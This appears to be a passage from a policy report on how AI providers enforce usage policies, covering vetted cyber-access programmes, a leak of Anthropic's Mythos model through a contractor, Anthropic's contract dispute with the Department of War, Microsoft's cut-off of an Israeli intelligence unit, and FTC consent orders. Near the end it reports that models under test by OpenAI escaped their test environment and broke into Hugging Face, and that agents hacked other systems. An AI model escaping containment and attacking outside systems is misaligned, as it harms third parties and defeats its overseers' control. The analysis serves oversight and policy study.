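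OpenAI also found that it had partly prepared for the wrong dangers. It had worried about political disinformation and capped the length of the model's answers to make long fake articles harder to write. A pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations. The hundreds of offenders OpenAI stopped included people advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies, misuses that had not featured prominently in its early risk assessments. A reviewer can ask only about misuse that somebody has already thought of, so OpenAI needed monitoring to find the rest.

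In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and in March 2023 it said a mostly automated system would replace the reviews. It justified the change by saying that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*. The reviews may still have been useful, because some developers may have made their apps safer in order to pass and others may never have applied. But reviewing thousands of harmless apps is expensive, and an app can change after launch, as Kogan's quiz did.

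### The programmes of late 2026

The simplest form of vetting is an identity check. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring API customers to verify their organisation with a government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes a banned account slower to replace, but it gives OpenAI almost no information about what the customer intends to do. The trusted-access programmes require more than proof of identity.

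#### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, in February 2026. Applicants prove their identity and describe their professional security work. In April the company was expanding the programme and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It is unclear how many people it has since admitted.

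Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. Under OpenAI's rules, only customers with Red approval get fewer refusals of security requests from the general models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes, first to a small number of approved customers because its misuse could make cyberattacks much worse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

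Members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program may test only systems they own or have permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers, which removes the end users an AI provider finds hardest to monitor. Members do not get zero data retention by default, so OpenAI can normally keep records of what they do. They can lose access if their traffic looks suspicious. *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, a Japanese version of OpenAI's application form, acknowledges that the checks will not prevent all misuse.

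#### Anthropic's Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to about 50 partners in a scheme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also reportedly received access (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

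A separate programme gave vetted security workers a single level of access to Anthropic's other models, with fewer refusals. In October, Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers, all of which include Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
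|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

Individuals must show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply their legal name, address and registration number. An established testing firm that wants Red Team access must also provide one independent proof of its work, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

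The checks on how a customer protects its access are weaker. Organisations attest that they have measures such as multi-factor login and, for the upper tiers, background checks on staff, which looks much like self-certification. But Anthropic can enforce some rules itself. In its own console, the upper two tiers work only with API keys turned off, and the Defense tier will stop accepting keys on December 15, 2026. After that, a stolen key would not give access to these abilities, whereas the hacker who attacked European political parties was able to use stolen keys for ordinary Claude accounts.

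Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data, although some organisations with an existing exemption may keep zero retention for internal work. Extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data are forbidden in every tier. Anthropic can limit or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a member that serves outside customers without approval can lose its membership.

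#### Biology

Members of the cyber programme still face Anthropic's biology filters. Life scientists apply through a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos 5.2 to those Anthropic approves. For everyone else, the Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic developed the scheme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by August 2026. It does not appear to have published how many it has enrolled.

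### What vetting adds to policing

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. Fable has filters that block risky work, and only vetted customers may use the model with fewer of them. Someone who defeats Fable's filters could therefore get much of what a vetted customer has. Defeating the safeguards on Opus 5.5, another generally available model, could also give someone similar capabilities. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on Anthropic's test of hacking scenarios, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Vetting can't replace policing here, because it works only if the filters keep stopping everyone who hasn't been vetted.

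It does make policing easier. At the error rate in the earlier invented example, 5,000 vetted customers would produce five false alarms instead of about 10,000. Real security work looks a lot like an attack, so a more realistic classifier might flag a tenth of those customers:

5,000 × 10% × 10 minutes ≈ 83 hours

Two or three investigators could check those in a week. They would also know who each customer was and what work it had described, which would help them tell an authorised test from a crime.

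Penalties also deter misuse more when the provider knows who its customers are. A testing firm that loses its approval can't easily produce another accreditation and another year of trading history. Criminals with good forgeries have less to lose, and asking for documents doesn't always keep them out. ChoicePoint asked its customers for documents, and identity thieves supplied them.

#### The Mythos leak

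Vetting can also fail when people who were never approved get in. A small group on the chat service Discord reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how they did it. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

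The group's members had been using Mythos regularly for about two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, though apparently not for attacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had extended beyond the contractor's systems. Anthropic's checks on Glasswing partners did not apply to the group, which got in through a supplier.

David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, considered a leak almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A calculation with invented numbers supports him. If 3,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is:

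1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The chance is about 7% for one team of 75, the limit in Anthropic's Red Team tier. But 40 such teams bring the total back to 3,000 people, so limiting the size of each team does not keep the whole programme safe as it grows. Lindner also believed, without offering direct evidence, that China must already have obtained the model.

### Who gets left out

Small firms have the most trouble proving that they deserve access. A testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a client reference or redacted report. The one-year rule would exclude a good firm that is only six months old. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier, however skilled they are.

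Anthropic's main answer is to give people a model's results without letting them instruct the model. Its scanning product, Claude Security, uses Mythos to look for flaws in a customer's code and returns a list with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that this is much less risky than direct access, and announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. The argument is reasonable, but a list of unfixed flaws is also valuable to an attacker, so the product is safe only if customers scan their own code and not someone else's.

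The arrangement also gives Anthropic power over possible competitors. Security companies need Anthropic's approval for each service they build on these abilities, and Anthropic sells its own scanning product. No abuse has come to light, but letting companies appeal to an outside body would guard against the kind of conduct alleged against Facebook.

Foreign users can lose access even if they have never misused a model. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Two weeks later, officials let Anthropic restore Mythos access for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models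 to Trump-approved customers*).

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that he had reviewed an analysis of Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, the ban took a tool away from defenders and denied attackers very little. Companies also struggled to understand how the White House chose "trusted partners" for early access to new models, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

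#### A safe harbour for researchers

Both vetting and policing create a particular problem for safety researchers. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, they have to ask it to, which may break the usage policy and get their accounts closed. If they apply for special access instead, the company they want to criticise decides whether they get it.

OpenAI runs a programme that gives outside researchers up to $1,000 in API credits. It covers only publicly available models, and OpenAI says that participants must still obey its usage policies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, called such programmes an inadequate substitute for independent access. It asked AI companies for two commitments:

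- A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, provided that the researchers followed accepted rules for disclosing what they found.
- A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers, or the company could offer a proper appeal to those it had suspended.

The technical commitment would probably make more difference, because AI providers rarely sue over their usage policies but often suspend accounts. Abusers could claim to be researchers, but independent vetting reduces that risk, and a provider could still block any request that was dangerous in itself. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) similarly recommended standard procedures for granting researchers access, perhaps run by the US government's shared computing programme for AI research. Either proposal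 would give the company being studied less control over which researchers get access.

### The limit set by open-weight models

No provider can vet the users of a model that anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, were still some months behind. These comparisons measure general ability, and the gap in a particular skill such as hacking may be longer or shorter. Developers can shorten the gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

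Vetting therefore buys time, and Anthropic presented Glasswing in those terms, as a chance for defenders to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking and fixing them had become the slow part. That is about 200 for each of the 50 partners. Suppose a partner can fix 25 a month and an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months:

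200 − (6 × 25) = 50 flaws still open

If the partner fixed 50 a month, it would finish in four months. Paying for more repairs can therefore help as much as a longer delay, although users also have to install each fix. In October, six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It announced free scans for open-source projects and on-site engineers for organisations that protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

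In biology, nobody can patch people against a new virus the way a company patches software. Delaying access still temporarily keeps the ability from most would-be attackers, and even a few months are worthwhile because a single attack could do so much harm. The benefit lasts longer if governments and laboratories use the time to improve vaccines and screen DNA orders better.

The delay does almost nothing to prevent ordinary fraud. Open-weight models have for years been able to write a convincing fake bank letter, so the man who cheated the retired teacher would not have needed to pass any vetting.

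## Do usage policies hold against governments and large customers?

Usage policies constrain governments less than they constrain ordinary customers. Several providers have rewritten their military rules or granted exceptions, usually without a public dispute. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits on US military use, and the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and every defence contractor. Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, but only after journalists reported what the unit was storing.

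### Anthropic and the Department of War

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users was already looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

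In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing the Department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond the usage limits. Still, it would be reasonable for a commander to object to having to call a supplier during a crisis.

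Anthropic had few ways to enforce the limits. Lin called them "a purely contractual limit", because the company could not see the Department's requests and could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. A monitoring tool scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. If the Department had accepted the two limits and then broken them, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak or a contractor.

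#### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Department exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

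The government then acted in three steps.

1. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for agencies such as the Department of War to phase them out.
2. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
3. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. The Department then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

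The original agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if that meant only $2 billion, refusing would cost 20 times as much as losing the agreement:

$2,000 million ÷ $100 million = 20

A private customer who dislikes a rule can take away its own business. The government also threatened Anthropic's business with other people.

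#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it publicly, given it no chance to respond first, and gone beyond what the law allowed. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin cancelled the designation under the first law and blocked the contractor ban and agencies' use of the president's order, but left the Department free to choose another supplier.

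The Washington court was less sympathetic. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, two of the three judges upheld that designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

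The first law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the second covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that the second law's test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Department could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

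Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label. If the majority's reading stands, any AI provider that writes a limit into a military contract gives the Department grounds to exclude it.

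On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought the court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December. For now, Claude remains excluded from the Department's supply chain, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other federal and commercial work.

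#### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government argued that the law already limits the military, and that elected leaders should decide everything within those limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, said a supplier cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court's majority also raised a practical concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

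Replying for Anthropic, Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human oversight, and that the company knew its models' failures better than its customer did. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows forms of monitoring that existing law was "not written to address". He also said Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms.

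The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop defence contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Anthropic has a stronger case on weapons, where a manufacturer's knowledge of its product's faults matters, than on surveillance, where it was largely making a political judgement that voters never authorised it to make. But requiring surveillance to be lawful is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the executive branch usually decides first whether its own surveillance is legal, often in secret, and a court may not review the question for years.

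#### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The agreement allowed the Department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, with conditions. According to the text OpenAI published, the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or the Department's policy requires human control. After public criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

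The weapons clause forbids little beyond what existing rules already forbade, though OpenAI said the contract would hold the Department to those rules even if they later changed. OpenAI also kept its models in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff. Anthropic's Amodei, a rival who had just lost the business, dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he may have been wrong. If the filters work as described, OpenAI could stop some forbidden requests, which Anthropic could not do under its more restrictive contract.

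In April 2026, Google reportedly agreed that its AI could be used for "any lawful government purpose" in classified work. According to The Information, the contract said the AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations, so the customer decides whether to keep to those intended limits.

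### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's dispute concerned a foreign government and mostly involved cloud storage. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit also used Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

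In May 2025, after looking into the Israeli military's use of its products, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the military had used them to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own computers. After the *Guardian* article, it hired an outside law firm and reviewed the matter again.

Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, rather than opening the unit's files, which its privacy commitments to customers ruled out. From these records it could tell how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was buying in the Netherlands and which AI services the ministry used, but not whose calls were in the files. The reporters had sources inside the unit and at Microsoft, so they knew more about the contents than the company's review could establish.

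On September 25, 50 days after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the evidence supported parts of the report and that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services. The unit had reportedly used the system since 2022, so detection took about three years. *The Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article. Disabling the services therefore probably did not stop the surveillance.

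The decision shows that a provider can enforce a rule against a state's intelligence service. But Microsoft gave up little, because it continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, and the unit's subscriptions were a tiny part of its revenue. Employees had also been protesting about the contracts for more than a year, which gave Microsoft another reason to stop supplying the unit.

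### How providers loosened their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to harm people or develop weapons. The Intercept noticed the change within days. Under the new policy, an army could use the models for paperwork, logistics or computer security. OpenAI said it wanted a clearer rule and cited work with a Pentagon research agency on securing software.

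Meta's usage policy for its open-weight Llama models forbade military and espionage uses. In November 2024, Meta kept the ban but announced an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model without permission. The ban had failed to stop them because they could simply download the model.

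Google made a broader change in February 2025, when it deleted from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The pledge applied to Google's own conduct, not its customers'.

Loosening a rule can be justified. A blanket military ban also excludes translation and medical planning, and a published exception is more honest than a ban the provider quietly ignores. But in each case the company changed its own rule without needing outside approval.

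### When does pressure win?

A provider can rewrite its own usage policy, grant an exception or overlook a breach. It has the most reason to do so when the customer is rich or can punish it. Facebook, for example, proposed to spare developers who spent $250,000 on advertising. Hegseth's ultimatum is an extreme example of a customer threatening punishment. Even Anthropic partly fits this pattern, since it had given up most of its military restrictions before it refused to give up the rest.

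That refusal is still strong evidence that money and power don't always override a provider's limits. Anthropic kept two limits even though it expected to lose billions. The limits were narrow, and Amodei had defended them in public, so retreating would have been embarrassing. The company also said that abandoning them would erode its founding purpose. A provider with less business elsewhere, or with no such purpose to protect, might well have signed.

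In other cases, enforcement also benefited the provider. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service. OpenAI was a large company but also a competitor, so cutting it off served Anthropic's commercial interest. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers cost it sales but pleased Washington. Neither case shows whether a provider will enforce a rule against a customer it badly wants to keep when the rule protects only third parties. Public evidence on this is scarce, partly because providers have no reason to announce breaches they overlook.

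One company's refusal also has a limited effect when others will sell to the same customer. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from". Anthropic prevented the Department from using Claude for the two purposes but could not stop it from using another model for them.

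## What could a consent order require of an AI provider?

A consent order could require an AI provider to check its customers, trace misuse to individual end users, keep records and meet numerical targets for stopping violations. The FTC could most easily get such an order from a provider that had broken its own safety promises. An order based only on customers' misuse of a model would be harder to get, since the FTC cancelled one such order in December 2025.

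### Rytr: the order the FTC took back

Rytr sells an AI writing service that once included a tool for writing customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool invented specific details unrelated to what the subscriber had typed, and that subscribers could generate unlimited reviews. Some had generated tens of thousands, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The FTC alleged that Rytr's review-writing tool gave others "the means by which they may mislead the public", which is illegal under a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities". It also alleged that offering the tool was an unfair practice. It did not accuse Rytr of posting fake reviews itself. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 16, 2024 banned it from selling any review-writing service for 20 years, though it could still sell its other writing tools.

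The FTC set the order aside on December 22, 2025, after 371 days, with Rytr's consent. The White House had told the agency to look for orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* listed three situations in which the doctrine may apply and found that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of them.

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had created any such material, or that any customer had actually used a false review.
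- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's tool had an honest use, because a customer could edit its output as the first draft of a real review.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law. The complaint alleged that some users generated huge numbers of reviews, but not that Rytr knew or should have known they were deceiving anyone.

The agency concluded that the unfairness charge also failed because the complaint did not show that the tool was likely to injure consumers substantially or that any injury would outweigh the tool's benefits.

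#### Who was right?

The FTC originally argued that the tool's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews, according to Inside Privacy. Andrew Ferguson, then a dissenting commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, replied that the same reasoning would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

The pencil comparison is weak because a pencil does not invent the details of a hotel stay, and its maker keeps no record of what people write. Somebody who generates tens of thousands of reviews has almost certainly not tried that many products. But the FTC could have looked for those reviews online, and it identified none in its complaint that had been posted. The ban was also broader than necessary. Limiting each subscriber's output, or requiring the tool to use only facts the subscriber supplied, would have dealt with most of the problem while still allowing honest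 use.

No court has ruled on the dispute, so a later commission could return to the original view. For now, the FTC's reading makes it hard to hold a provider liable for what customers do with a general-purpose model, because such a model has many honest uses and the customer decides what to ask for. The FTC's best argument would therefore be that the provider knew about the misuse. If Anthropic's investigators had found that the dating-app studio was deceiving its users and Anthropic had kept serving it, the FTC would have had a much stronger case than it had against Rytr.

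This test gives an advantage to providers that don't monitor their traffic. They can say they did not know about misuse, while a provider that monitors learns of it and becomes responsible for acting on it. "Reason to know" is meant to cover some wilful ignorance, but the FTC did not think Rytr's own usage records were enough. A consent order could remove this advantage by requiring the provider to monitor.

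### Where a new order could come from

#### Harm by the company's own agents

The investigations of late 2026 are mostly not about downstream misuse. In the incident that changed the debate, models that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running the models itself, with no developer or end user involved.

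Ferguson has been much tougher on this kind of harm than he was on Rytr. He objects to companies talking about AI agents as though the agents were responsible. He said in September that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, treated the remark as the administration's clearest statement yet on liability for autonomous agents.

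For an API, though, Ferguson's reasoning suggests that the customer is responsible, because the customer tells the model what to do. By that reasoning, OpenAI would be responsible for the Hugging Face breach and the fraudster for the fake bank letter. Even a strict order requiring OpenAI to build stronger test environments could therefore do nothing about misuse by its customers.

#### The FTC's inquiry

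The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, in a probe it had opened that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the probe also covers METR, which evaluates AI models.

On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wanted marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also planned to make senior executives testify. No complaint appears to have followed by early December.

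The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering deception claims, which would avoid the difficulties of the Rytr case. For example, OpenAI has said that it runs classifiers to help enforce its rules protecting minors. If the FTC found that OpenAI had switched them off for its biggest customers, it could argue that the company had misled the public. It would not have to prove that OpenAI knew what any particular customer was doing.

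Zweifel-Keegan suggested that the agency might also enforce the safety pledge that AI companies signed at the White House on September 29. But *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the pledge's rules resembled what the companies were already doing. A company can therefore follow them without changing much.

#### States, Europe and Congress

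State attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer protection laws. On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) and Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A group of states sued OpenAI on October 14 for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety. These cases mainly concern OpenAI's own product, but a settlement could include rules for developers who build on its API.

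The European Commission can act against an AI provider without its consent. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also make binding the commitments offered by a provider whose model poses a systemic risk. This is the closest European equivalent of a consent order. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had hacked other systems.

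Congress could replace case-by-case orders with general rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, described three major proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability would apply more naturally to harm caused by an escaped agent than to fraud planned by a customer.

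### A settlement with numbers in it

The FTC's Facebook orders required a "reasonable" privacy programme or regular monitoring, but set no target for how much misuse the company had to catch. A 2022 settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta did set numerical targets, but these addressed alleged discrimination by race and sex in how Meta's software chose which users saw housing advertisements.

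Meta paid a penalty of only $115,054, the legal maximum, but it also had to build a new system for delivering those advertisements. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets, and the Justice Department said the court would oversee compliance until June 27, 2026.

The settlement compares two groups: the people who were eligible to see an advertisement and the people to whom Meta showed it. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, counted by how many advertisements of any kind they see. If men receive 40% of the views of a particular housing advertisement and women 60%, the gap, which the settlement calls variance, is:

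½ × (|50% − 40%| + |50% − 60%|) = 10%

Meta then had to keep the gap below 5% or 10% for a set share of its housing advertisements. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, found in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that Meta met every target between May and August 2024.

| Gap | Target, ads with at least 300 views | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
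| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse had calculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match is only limited evidence that Meta's figures were accurate. Meta had also proposed Guidehouse for the job and paid it.

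#### An independent test

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They bought pairs of identical ads for products such as golf and hair care, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switched on the new system. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure delivery by race and half by sex.

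The racial gap exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from advertisements that the system had already adjusted, which probably makes the system look more effective than it was. The gap by sex was smaller, already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

The best evidence for making a target binding came from a smaller comparison. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, for which no agreement set a target. The researchers ran the hair product advertisement under each label.

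| Label on the same advertisement | Share of views that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| Housing (binding target) | 43–44% |
| Jobs or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% |
| None | 60–65% |

The voluntary version had little effect. This was a test of one advertisement shown to three audiences, so it is not proof, but the same company did much better with similar software where it had to meet a numerical target.

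Meeting the settlement's target also had drawbacks that the settlement did not measure. The system reduced the number of people who saw an advertisement by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. For the hair product, it often narrowed the gap by showing the advertisement to fewer people in both groups.

Imana and colleagues also found ways Meta could have met the targets without achieving their purpose. Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly equal. Small and large advertisements also count the same. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so a company allowed to miss its target for 19% of advertisements could miss it for most views. The researchers did not find that Meta had done this.

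### An illustrative order

Suppose the AI company behind the letter-writing app had advertised that it screened for fraud and removed repeat offenders, and the FTC found that it did little of either. The company might settle on the following hypothetical terms. No regulator has proposed them, and all the numbers are invented.

#### 1. Customer checks that depend on the model

For an ordinary model, the provider would automatically confirm the customer's payment details and business registration. For a model that could help someone break into computers or make a pathogen, the provider would also need proof of the customer's work from an independent source, such as a public register. The provider would have to assign each model to one of these levels before releasing it and explain the choice to the FTC.

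The provider would have to check a customer again when the customer's traffic no longer matched the stated purpose. Kogan was a researcher when he registered his quiz and a commercial supplier a few months later. If the letter-writing firm's traffic suddenly filled with messages from banks, the provider would have to ask the firm why.

#### 2. End-user identifiers

Any developer with more than 1,000 users would label every request with a coded identifier for the user who sent it. If the provider found that a user was committing fraud, it would have to block that user's identifier within a day and tell the developer.

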